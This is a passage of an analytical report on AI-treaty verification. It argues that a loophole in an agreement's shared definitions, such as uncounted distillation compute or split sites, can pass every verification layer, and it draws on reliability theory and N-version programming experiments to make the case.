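# Shared definitions as a single point of failure in layered AI verification

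## How one definition reaches every verification layer

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would bind states to common rules about how they build or use AI systems. Verification means checking that the other parties follow those rules. Verification researchers usually propose several separate checks, or layers, so that a party that evades one must still get past the others. But every layer checks conduct against the same specification, which is the agreement's written rules and definitions. If that text leaves out something important, a party can comply with it and pass every layer while defeating its purpose. This is a shared specification loophole. Engineers would call the result a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards.

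No AI treaty with layered verification is in force. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that in November the two leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made by AI, though neither side has explained how that will work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) goes further than these agreements by examining how the two countries could turn governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check. A loophole can enter at that step, before anyone installs a sensor.

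### What an agreement might limit, and why rivals would want to check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) sorts possible agreements between states into five families: transferring knowledge, transferring resources such as chips, pooling resources, preparing for emergencies, and regulating AI development and deployment under shared rules. According to the paper, states could verify pooling today, but would need some years of serious effort before they could verify rules about data-centre computation. Layered verification is mainly a plan for the fifth family, regulation under shared rules. Those rules might require developers to test the most advanced ("frontier") models for dangerous abilities, disclose how much computation went into them, or stop work on a model that poses unmanageable risks.

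Rivals want verification because a side that holds back alone could fall behind. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, where two parties who would both gain from cooperating fail to do so because neither can rely on the other. Satellites and spies let a state observe a rival without permission, but they reveal little about what a computer is calculating. The inspected state has to help its rival learn that.

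Most proposals start from computing hardware because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. Chip production is also concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Drafters therefore set limits on the number of computing operations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that states might ideally restrict AI on the basis of an internationally approved safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The field does not yet understand safety well enough for that, so they use a limit on training computation as a proxy. MIRI, the research institute that published the paper, describes the proxy in its *Summary* as useful but imperfect.

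### A toy agreement

The examples throughout use an invented agreement with two rules. A party must report every training run above 10^26 operations. It must also declare every site above a size limit and open each declared facility to verification. An operation here is one floating-point operation (FLOP), such as an addition or multiplication. An H100, a common AI chip, can do at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. At half that rate, ten thousand H100s would take just under four months to reach 10^26.

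Suppose the drafters count only the operations a developer performs while adjusting a new model's weights, the numbers set during training. Suppose also that the operator of a declared facility must account for everything its chips do, so that others can check for unreported runs. Two kinds of conduct would then fall just outside the definitions.

In the data-writing case, a developer has its strongest existing model write a large body of text, using 6 × 10^25 operations, and then trains a new model on that text with another 8 × 10^25. (Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation.) The project took 1.4 × 10^26 operations in total, but only the 8 × 10^25 used for training count, so the developer has nothing to report. If the new model is as capable as one from a reportable run, the rule has failed to cover the kind of model it was meant to cover.

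In the split-site case, a party keeps a large stock of chips in many linked buildings, each just under the size limit, and declares none of them.

### Four subgoals and six layers

The most detailed layered design comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They imagine a Prover, who must show compliance, and a Verifier, who checks it. The Prover first declares its large computing clusters and what it uses them for. The Verifier then has four subgoals:

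- 1.A: confirm that the Prover really did the training or other work it declared.
- 1.B: confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require.
- 2.A: confirm that the declared clusters did no large undeclared work.
- 2.B: confirm that no large undeclared clusters exist.

Baker and colleagues built this list to be deductively valid. If all four subgoals are met, no large-scale use of computing can have broken the rules. That is a strength, but it also limits the scheme, because it can only show compliance, which the rules alone define. Meeting all four subgoals establishes nothing about conduct that the rules permit by oversight.

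Each of the six layers could in principle complete every subgoal in its own way. The first relies on security features inside the AI chips. One of these, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software, which then logs the chip's activity and signs certificates about it. When the Prover loads a job, it labels the job as training or inference (running a finished model) and identifies where the weights and data will be stored in memory. The system software checks those labels against the code and the chips' activity.

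Two layers work from outside the chip. Network taps copy a random sample of the data that chips or servers exchange, and analysts compare the sample with the traffic that the declared work should produce. Analog sensors record power draw and similar signals, which the Verifier uses for a kind of bookkeeping. One version estimates how many chip-hours the declared work explains:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

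The Verifier then compares that figure with the metered chip-hours. In the data-writing case, the developer declares both jobs, which total 1.4 × 10^26 operations. At half of an H100's peak rate, they would take about 39 million chip-hours. If the meters also show about 39 million, the declaration matches the readings and the sensors have worked correctly.

The remaining three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes give staff a protected way to report violations. Interviews may lead staff to reveal violations unintentionally, through inconsistent answers. National intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the Prover's consent.

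The technical layers are far from ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until research makes substantial progress, and they doubt that the security features in current chips are robust. But solving these problems of execution would not close a loophole in the text.

### What a signature or a proof establishes

In attestation, a chip signs a statement about what it is or what it ran, using a secret key that its owner cannot read or replace. The Verifier can check that the signature came from that chip and that nobody has since altered the statement. If the hardware is secure, the Verifier has good reason to believe the statement.

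A cryptographic proof lets a Verifier confirm that a given program produced a given result from data the Verifier never sees. Suppose the program adds up the operations of every job that counts as training and outputs whether the total exceeds 10^26. For the developer in the data-writing case, the correct output is "no" because the 6 × 10^25 operations used to generate text don't count as training. The proof of that output is sound, and stronger cryptography would only make the Verifier more confident in the same answer.

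In both cases the Verifier learns that a stated claim is true. The people who wrote the rules are responsible for whether it was the right claim to ask for. Hardware designers make a similar distinction. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that power meters and bandwidth monitors added to existing data centres could attest to their own measurements but not to the computation inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a monitoring method that produces raw evidence of compute use and leaves the judgement of compliance to a later step.

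Secrecy further limits what a Verifier can see. States will not accept inspections that leak model weights or military data, so Baker and colleagues suggest that a compliance test could output as little as a yes or a no. This is a sensible protection against espionage, but it also means that a Verifier can have a complete record of the data-writing case inside a sealed machine and receive only a yes or a no about it. Human auditors who devise new tests as they go might notice the pattern, but they would need to see more intermediate results, each of which could leak secrets.

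### Conduct just outside the definitions

The table applies the toy agreement to both cases and assumes that every layer works perfectly.

| Layer | What it takes from the definitions | Its report on the data-writing case | Its report on the split-site case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Which jobs are training; which operations enter the total | Accurate certificates for one inference job and one training run below the threshold | None: the duty to supply certificates begins at the size limit |
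| Network taps | Which sites need taps; which declared jobs the traffic should match | Traffic matches both declared jobs | None: no taps on site |
| Analog sensors | Which sites need meters; which jobs can explain chip-hours | Chip-hours add up | None: no meters on site |
| Whistleblowers | Which violations staff may report | No listed violation, though staff know what the text was for | No listed violation, though staff know the buildings work together |
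| Interviews | Which questions the parties have agreed | Truthful answers match the declarations | Truthful answers put each building under the limit |
| National intelligence | What a government can allege as a breach | Perhaps a picture of the whole project, but no breach | Perhaps the location of the buildings, but no breach |

These entries are deductions from published designs, with some invented details about who must install what. They show that a loophole can pass six working layers, but not how often real drafters would leave one. A careful drafter can also close a particular gap. Baker and colleagues, for instance, treat chips under one controller as a single cluster even when they are in different locations, which would catch the split-site case.

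Because the undeclared buildings hold no taps or meters, a party could also use them for a training run well above 10^26 operations and not report it. That would plainly breach the reporting rule, and the gap in the site rule would have helped to hide the breach.

### Four different problems

Such an agreement can go wrong in four ways, and adding more layers helps with only some of them.

A hidden breach is conduct that the text forbids and the layers fail to detect. For example, a developer might perform 2 × 10^26 counted operations and declare only half of them. The layers are meant to detect such breaches, and adding a good one makes concealment harder. Baker and colleagues point out that the human layers also protect the technical ones, since a state that tampers with chips needs engineers, who could reveal the tampering.

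An ambiguous text leaves honest parties unsure what it forbids. Had the toy agreement mentioned "training runs" with no definition, one party could have counted the generated text and another left it out. More measurement would not settle their dispute, since both may agree on every fact. They need an interpretation. (An ambiguous finding is something else: the rule is clear and the evidence is not.)

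When a clear text has a gap, nobody disputes the facts or the meaning. The data-writing case is an example, and it has a basis in current practice. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, took 90–99% of training computation. Developers have since come to rely on distillation, generated data and further training for reasoning, and current rules often don't count the operations behind these methods.

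A threshold that once fitted its purpose can become outdated in two ways. As algorithms improve, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations may produce a model that used to take 10^26, so the rule no longer covers every model it should. As chips get cheaper, more developers pass 10^26, so the rule also covers models that are no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI concludes from its projections that regulators must either raise a fixed threshold over time or cope with many qualifying models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators update such thresholds and combine them with other measures. A gap can exist on the day of signature, while a threshold goes out of date afterwards, so a review date helps more with outdated thresholds than with gaps.

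Gaps and outdated thresholds produce shared specification loopholes directly. An ambiguity does so only if every layer adopts the same permissive reading.

### Who could notice anyway

People are the most likely to notice, because they know what a job is for. An engineer who prepared the generated text knows that it went into the new model. Large projects employ many such people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Automating AI research could shrink those numbers.

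Staff can know what their employer is doing and still have no violation to report. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, relevant staff would regularly visit an office that the Verifier secures, so that the employer cannot tell who has talked. But the parties would first agree on the limits of protected disclosure, and interviewers would keep to a similarly narrow set of questions. The programme might pay only for allegations that the Verifier can confirm independently. An engineer who describes the data-writing case has not alleged a violation, so she has no clear claim to the reward and perhaps none to the protection.

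She would need the right to report conduct that seems to defeat the agreement's purpose even where it breaks no rule, with the same protection as any other whistleblower. Someone would also need authority to act on her report. Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses, from requests for clarification through focused investigations to temporary shutdowns, but each is meant for cases where compliance is in doubt, and here the party has clearly complied. Parties may well resist giving her this wider mandate. They keep interview questions narrow so that interviewers cannot fish for trade secrets, and "does anything here defeat the purpose of the agreement?" is a very broad question.

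Intelligence agencies can investigate questions outside any agreed list. If one learned of the data-writing case, its government could protest, demand an amendment or threaten to withdraw. But it could not show the other parties a breach, and they may have no way to check its sources.

### The question that verification research leaves open

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", which is a fair description of the mechanisms. A flaw in a chip's security need not affect a power meter, and neither has much bearing on whether an employee will disclose what they know. But Baker and colleagues do not claim that the layers are independent of the rules. They write that even a robustly verified limit on training operations needs a separate analysis of whether it addresses the policy concern. They call the precise specification of effective rules a critical open challenge,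 but leave it out of scope because governments and companies already work on it more than on the hardware problems the paper lists. In one place they suggest a way to vary the test as well as duplicate the equipment, which is to run a second set of model evaluations on separate chips, possibly with different test data.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) makes a similar division, splitting an agreement into rules, institutions and technical mechanisms, and analyses only the mechanisms. Of the eight proposals it compares, seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and five include protections for whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement must specify which types of chip to track before any of these can enforce a computing threshold.

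The designers have worked out in some detail how six layers could establish that a party kept a rule. They have not settled whether keeping the rule achieves what the parties wanted, which is the question the rest of this report addresses.

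## Reliability theory: why more layers do not remove a shared flaw

The case for several layers starts with multiplication. Suppose each verification layer misses a fraction p of the conduct that an agreement's drafters wanted to catch, and suppose a miss by one layer makes a miss by another no more likely. Then N layers all miss the same case with probability

$$P(\text{all } N \text{ miss}) = p^N$$

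If each layer independently misses 10% of cases, three layers together miss one case in a thousand and six miss one in a million. By this arithmetic, even a fairly weak layer is well worth adding.

The argument depends on the second supposition, which engineers borrowed from hardware, where parts mostly wear out separately. From the late 1970s, some hoped it would also hold for software through N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. It did not hold, and the theory that explains why applies to verification with few changes. A program version corresponds to a layer, an input to a case of conduct, and a failure to a layer passing conduct it should have flagged. A coincident failure, where two or more versions fail on the same input, corresponds to two or more layers wrongly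 passing the same case.

### Some cases are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined all the programmers who might have written a given program. For each input x, θ(x) is the fraction of them whose version would get x wrong. A random version therefore fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs.

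Now draw two versions from teams that never communicated. On any particular input they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

and for N versions the chance that all fail is E[θ^N]. The term E[θ]² is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. So the versions fail together more often than independence predicts, although each team worked alone.

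Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. The two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

When failures are rare, the difference can be much larger. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and every version handles it correctly. On the other four, the probability θ that a random version fails ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A random version fails on 0.58% of uses, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on about 0.0034% of uses. They actually fail together on 0.37%, roughly 110 times as often. One version's failure is strong evidence that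 the input is hard, and a second version then fails with probability 0.37/0.58, or about 64%.

Extra versions still help. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, a majority vote among five versions cuts failures about a hundredfold, but the cut would be more than a hundred-thousandfold if versions failed independently. Experiments support the theory that they do not. John Knight and Nancy Leveson rejected independence for 27 student programs in 1986, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus rejected it for 48 AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

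Verification probably has hard cases too. A training run only slightly above a threshold would be hard for every layer that estimates computation to detect, because a small measurement error could hide it.

### Layers that work in different ways

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams worked by the same process. A power meter and an interview have much less in common than two such programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalised the model by giving each development method its own difficulty function. For one version from method A and one from method B,

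$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out the extreme case in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*: A and B never fail together if, for every input, at least one of them never gets it wrong.

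Mixing chip records, sensors and people makes sense because a case that defeats one layer may be easy for another. For example, tampering that corrupts a chip's log may leave its power draw unchanged. But Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming such negative covariance in a real application, and they describe the one experimental example they cite as rather contrived. They still expect a mix of methods to beat repeated use of one, provided the individual versions are equally reliable. Engineers have to measure how much the mix improves reliability.

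### The floor under joint failure

In both models, versions fail because the people who wrote them made mistakes. But a layer can follow its specification correctly and still let conduct through a gap in it. Salako and Strigini allow for this by adding influences shared by all teams, such as errors in the specification. The failures of two versions are then no longer independent, even on a single known input, because one version's failure is evidence that the shared influence was bad.

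In the data-writing case, suppose there is a 20% chance that the drafters will leave the operations spent on generating text out of the agreement's total. If they do, every layer that follows the agreement passes the case. If they don't, each layer independently misses it 10% of the time. A single layer therefore passes the case with probability 28%. Multiplying that figure by itself, as if the layers shared no flaw, gives a 7.8% chance that two layers both pass it. The actual chance is 20.8%, of which 20 percentage points come from the drafting omission.

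Once the text is final, what matters is how much conduct falls into its gaps. Let q be the share of purpose-defeating cases that the text permits. For those cases θ = 1, since every faithful layer passes them. For the rest, let each layer miss a fraction p, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{all } N \text{ miss}) = q + (1-q)\,p^N \;\geq\; q$$

With q = 2% and p = 10%, a single layer misses 11.8% of all cases. The table compares the true joint miss rate with the estimate an analyst would get by measuring that 11.8% and multiplying it across layers.

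| Layers | Joint misses if the analyst multiplies | Joint misses with the shared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.16% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 0.0003% | 2.0% |

The first three layers are worth having because they remove most of the ordinary misses. The next three only reduce the total miss rate from 2.1% to 2.0%, but an analyst who multiplies the miss rates together, as if the layers failed independently, would believe those three had made the system hundreds of times safer.

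Using different mechanisms doesn't lower the floor, because both difficulty functions equal 1 inside the gap. With two layers, the gap alone produces a covariance of q(1−q)(1−p)², about 1.6 percentage points, which is the whole difference between 1.4% and 3.0%. Even if negative covariance on the other cases reduced the second term of the formula to zero, q would remain. Only layers that apply differently written rules could avoid sharing the gap.

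In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues derive the same formula for a problem in cryptography. The Rabin-Miller test checks whether a number is prime. Each round wrongly accepts a non-prime with probability at most 1/4, so k rounds should reduce the error probability to at most 4^−k. But a stray memory error can alter the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the probability of this at about 2.6 × 10^−13 for code that has been in ordinary memory for a month, which is more than 2^80 times the error rate that designers aim for. Further rounds can't reduce this probability, but error-correcting memory can because it acts on the cause that all the rounds share.

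### What unanimous passes prove

Suppose a Verifier doesn't know which of three kinds of party it faces. An honest party keeps to the agreement's purpose, a cheat breaks a rule and hides it, and a loophole user obeys the rules while defeating their purpose. The Verifier initially assigns these probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. Honest parties and loophole users pass every layer, and a cheat passes each layer 10% of the time.

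After three passes, the probability of a cheat has dropped from 10% to about 0.01%, while that of an honest party has risen to 88.9% and that of a loophole user to 11.1%. Three more passes leave these last two figures unchanged. The odds of an honest party over a loophole user are still eight to one, as they were at the start, because both were certain to produce the same results.

So the passes are good evidence against a hidden breach, but they are not evidence against a loophole in the shared specification. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, similarly warned of "high conformity to the wrong specification" in programs. To tell the two parties apart, the Verifier needs an observation that is more likely for one than for the other, such as a test showing that an unreported model is as capable as the reportable ones.

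Agreement can even count against a conclusion. Gunn and colleagues analyse police line-ups, using experiments in which witnesses failed to pick out the real culprit 48% of the time. Many witnesses in a row are therefore unlikely to identify the suspect even if the suspect is guilty, and a long run of identifications starts to suggest that the line-up is biased. If 1% of line-ups are badly biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks below 95% after three unanimous witnesses and then declines.

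Verification differs because an honest party should pass nearly every check, so a clean record is unsurprising and confidence levels off. Confidence could fall if honest parties often set off false alarms while loophole users prepared their records more carefully. If each layer flagged 5% of honest parties and no loophole users, six clean results would leave the Verifier about 85% confident of honesty, less than the 88.9% above.

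### When a party can choose its conduct

The figure q is an average over some mix of cases. An average is suitable for accidental failures, because random inputs aren't chosen to hit a program's faults. But a government can read the agreement, find the gap and plan a project around it.

Computer security has the same problem. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) observe that attackers control the mix of attacks and may use a newly discovered hole intensively until someone fixes it. They note that breaking into N servers takes about N times the effort of breaking into one if each has its own well-chosen password, but little more effort than breaking into one if they all share a defect that opens a back door.

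A party that wants a restricted model faces a similar comparison:

$$\text{cost of a hidden breach} = C_{\text{hide}}(N) + (1-p^N)\,L$$

$$\text{cost of the loophole} = C_{\text{gap}}$$

Here C_hide is the resources needed to conceal the work from N layers, L is the loss if the others find out, and C_gap is the extra resources needed to do the work in the way the loophole permits. Adding layers makes a breach harder to conceal but does not change C_gap. Once the party would lose less by using the loophole than by committing a breach, further layers give it no reason to stop.

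Suppose a single reportable run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have produced a model as good as the one in the data-writing case, which took 1.4 × 10^26 in total. The loophole then requires about 17% more computation and carries no risk of a proven breach. Any developer willing to use the extra computation will choose the loophole every time, so close to 100% of such developers' projects will escape, even if q is 2%.

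If drafters close nineteen of twenty equally common gaps, q falls from 2% to 0.1%, but a determined party will move to the twentieth if it is easy to exploit. Making the easiest route harder can do more good than a large cut in q. Drafters should therefore track how much effort is needed to use the easiest route that still gives a party what it wants.

The average can also overstate the danger, because a party may not have found a particular gap, may gain nothing from the conduct it permits, or may value the agreement too much to risk its collapse. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability still applies when opponents act deliberately, because the defender remains uncertain about what they know and will do. But the probabilities then have to account for the opponents' choices.

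### What the formula leaves out

Nobody can measure q directly. Littlewood and colleagues note that estimating θ for even one input would take many independently developed programs. Estimating q would also require listing the ways to defeat an agreement's purpose and judging how likely each one is, and drafters who had such a list would use it to close the gaps. The 2% in the example is invented. The inequality holds for any value, but it can't show whether a real agreement has a gap worth worrying about.

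The formula also sets θ to exactly 1 inside the gap, which fits a clear omission better than an ambiguity. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program. Testing the programs against one another revealed only faults caused by omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five of these faults appeared in a single version and two in a pair of versions, because the teams had read the text differently. If the designers of six layers each independently had a 60% chance of choosing a permissive reading, all six would choose it less than 5% of the time.

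However, parties to an agreement would probably want every layer to use one official reading, which pushes θ back towards 0 or 1. Salako and Strigini describe the same trade-off in software projects, where a clarification sent to every team can remove one source of shared error and spread another.

Human layers weaken the assumption further, because people may recognise a loophole. If people report a fraction h of the gap cases to someone who can act, the floor drops to q(1−h). With h = 30%, a floor of 2% drops to 1.4%. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear even for real violations, since it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. If a programme covers only listed violations, h could be close to zero.

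## Experiments with independently written programs

Reliability theory cannot predict how often separately written programs will fail together, or which mistakes will cause this. Researchers have studied both questions since the late 1970s by running several teams' versions on the same inputs and counting how often versions fail on the same input. These experiments are good evidence about mistakes that separate teams share, but only some of the experiments could detect a fault in the specification itself. People who cite them often overlook this limitation.

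### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985; journal version 1986) reports the best-known experiment. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. It tested fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the answers by logical rules. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 yes-or-no outputs was wrong.

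The students tested their own programs, and Knight and Leveson then accepted a version once it had passed tests on 200 random inputs. They used a different set of inputs for each version because a single set would have removed the same faults from all of them. After that, they ran every version on one million inputs that imitated real use. Six versions never failed, the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on 0.9%.

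To test independence, they needed to know how many coincident failures chance alone would produce. If version i fails on a fraction p_i of inputs, then under independence the probabilities that no version fails and that exactly one fails are

$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j)$$

Over T inputs, the expected number on which two or more versions fail is therefore T(1 − P_0 − P_1). For Knight and Leveson's million inputs, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts this at 127. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times the expected number and roughly 100 standard deviations above it.

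Programmers made related mistakes even when they worked at different universities and had different levels of experience. Every correlated failure involved versions from both universities. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a student who had none. Many of the faults looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs.

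Bishop offers a partial explanation, which he calls error masking. Suppose a program outputs "yes" if any of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition can only show when all the others are false, which happens with probability P_F. Let two versions contain unrelated mistakes that produce wrong internal values with probabilities a and b. Their visible failure rates are aP_F and bP_F, but they visibly fail together at a rate of abP_F, because the same inputs expose both. The ratio of actual to expected coincident failures is

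$$\frac{ab\,P_F}{(aP_F)(bP_F)} = \frac{1}{P_F}$$

If the other conditions are all false on a tenth of inputs, the two versions fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even though their programmers made no common mistake. The missile program contains many such steps, and Bishop suggests it may be close to a worst case. The factor of ten is therefore a poor guide to other programs, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they used.

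### Why the experiment could not detect a flawed specification

Knight and Leveson attributed the failures to mistakes in the programs, so this result does not prove that a shared specification makes separate teams fail together. Bishop explains that they had grounds to rule out the specification because it had been through careful independent review and built on an earlier NASA study, *An experiment in software reliability*, in which several teams had already written radar-tracking software of this kind. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, nevertheless list "shared interpretations of ambiguous specifications" among the causes.

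The experiment also could not have detected a clearly stated error in the specification, because Knight and Leveson compared every output with that of a reference program written to the same specification. If the specification had contained a wrong launch rule, the reference program and every version that followed the specification would have applied it, and the experiment would have recorded no failure on the inputs where that rule gave a bad result.

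Suppose twenty teams each write a program to report whether a developer's training compute exceeds the toy agreement's threshold. In the data-writing case, every correct program outputs "no", as does the reference program, so the researchers record twenty successes. The failure rate is zero when measured against the agreement's text but 100% when measured against its purpose.

These experiments can reveal ambiguous wording in a specification, but not wording that is clear and wrong. If some programmers read a passage differently from the person who wrote the reference program, their programs' outputs will differ from the reference program's, and the researchers will investigate. According to Shape of Code, people often suggest the shared specification as a cause of common mistakes, but there is no known published study of its effect. Researchers could test this by giving some teams a flawed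 specification and others a sound one, then checking whether each group's programs achieve the intended result.

### The dispute with Avizienis

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a founder of N-version programming, objected that Knight and Leveson had not properly tested it. In his view, the method required several versions of a program and also a development process with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules for isolating the teams (Avizienis 1990, in *Software Fault Tolerance*). He and his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had documented no such rules, had chosen a small problem with a six-page specification, and had tested the programs too little. They contrasted the result with a UCLA study of six flight-control programs, in which identical faults were rare.

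Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had enforced isolation, and some of the programmers were 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other. Their versions failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The flight-control study had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults cannot test independence. They also pointed out that Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues had confirmed their result with the same kind of data from twenty NASA programs. That group included John Kelly, a former student of Avizienis and a critic of the original experiment.

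Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence. Avizienis was right that procedures matter, as later experiments with far fewer shared faults suggest. But the two sides had also written very different specifications. UCLA's was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, and Avizienis's team later acknowledged that part of it was overspecified. Knight and Leveson had left out such instructions so that the programmers could choose their own designs.

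A detailed specification gives programmers fewer chances to misread it, but one wrong decision in it affects every version of the program. An official interpretation of a shared definition creates the same trade-off for verification layers.

### Specification faults that survived testing

Other experiments did find faults in their specifications. In the KFK experiment, which Bishop reviews, researchers obtained three versions of a program to shut down a nuclear reactor, each written in a different language. They found 104 faults, 12 of which came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification. On these figures, testing removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only 2 of the 12 specification faults. In ten cases, two of the three versions had the same fault.

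Testers usually work from the specification too, which would help explain the difference. A test based on the specification can catch a programmer's slip that makes the program depart from it. If the specification leaves out a case, neither the programmer nor the tester has a reason to think of it.

PODS is the three-country reactor-protection project in which comparing the finished programs revealed only faults caused by the requirements. A follow-up measured how far such faults made programs fail together. The researchers modified early versions so that they could switch individual faults on and off, then calculated a dependency factor for each pair of faults:

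$$D = \frac{P(\text{both fail})}{P(A \text{ fails})\,P(B \text{ fails})}$$

A value of 1 means independence. Most of the pairs with high values involved known problems in the requirements. This directly links flawed requirements to coincident failure, which Knight and Leveson's data cannot do. Some other pairs had values far below 1 because one program's mistake could only make it wrongly output 1 and the other's could only make it wrongly output 0, so the two were never wrong on the same input.

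In the same follow-up, the researchers found a fault shared by programs that the original project had considered perfect, but only when they compared those programs with a newly debugged set. An incorrect acceptance test had caused the fault. Of all the faults in these experiments, this one most resembles a shared specification loophole, because the standard for accepting the programs was wrong.

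*Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1990) includes an analysis of the faults in the second, larger NASA experiment. Twenty two-person teams each wrote a navigation program that estimates acceleration from a set of sensors, some of which may have failed. The teams worked from an English specification, and their programs had to pass 75 acceptance tests. Other programmers then ran the programs through about 1,200 harder tests and corrected the faults they found.

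One unclear passage, about what to calculate when a sensor had already failed, led to faults in 15 of the 20 versions. The analysis attributes these faults to the wording and the programmers' limited knowledge of navigation. Nine teams misunderstood the rules for detecting a newly failed sensor, seven in one way and two in another. On one yes-or-no output, eight versions gave the same wrong answer to the same input. These matching errors came from several faults acting together.

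The researchers judged the programs against a "golden" program that they had tested and inspected at length. During the harder tests they found a fault in the golden program too, corrected it, and added five test cases for the function it had missed. A reference program can therefore fail to match its own specification, and people found this fault because they also inspected the code and outputs.

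Programmers also overlooked special cases and failed to initialize variables, and specification faults were not the most common cause of trouble in these programs. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, another report on a twenty-version experiment, counts 61 distinct faults, of which seven were shared. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

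Vouk and McAllister's report also describes programmers who readily departed from the written specification when they thought it illogical or believed they had a better general rule. This habit is a nuisance when programs have to match, but it could help an inspector recognise a loophole.

### What better procedures removed

Before the harder tests, the NASA researchers clarified the specification by adding all the answers and amendments they had sent to programmers during development. With the clarified text, those tests removed every known specification fault, and more than 900,000 further inputs revealed no new ones. Subtle programming mistakes remained, some of them shared by up to five versions.

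In the UCLA flight-control study, a coordinator sent every correction to all the teams and checked that they had acted on it. Bishop reports that only two of the study's 93 faults were common faults related to the specification. One came from illegible text and the other from a failure to act on a change, and the organisers altered their procedures to prevent both. The next study, by the University of Iowa and the aerospace company Rockwell, found no specification-related faults after acceptance testing. Its teams asked an average of 11 questions each, compared with 150 in the NASA experiment, which suggests the initial specification was much clearer. After a second round of acceptance tests, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults.

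Drafters could copy much of this by asking separate groups to apply a draft definition to the same cases, investigating every disagreement, and sending the resulting clarification to everyone. But the procedure starts only when somebody asks a question or two versions disagree. The toy agreement's rule about which operations count is clear, so all the groups could apply it the same way without asking any questions.

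Vouk and McAllister give a formula that makes this limit precise. Suppose testers compare the outputs of N versions on one input and investigate any difference. The probability that they detect a failure is

$$P_D = 1 - \left[\gamma\,P(\text{at least one fails}) + P(\text{none fails})\right]$$

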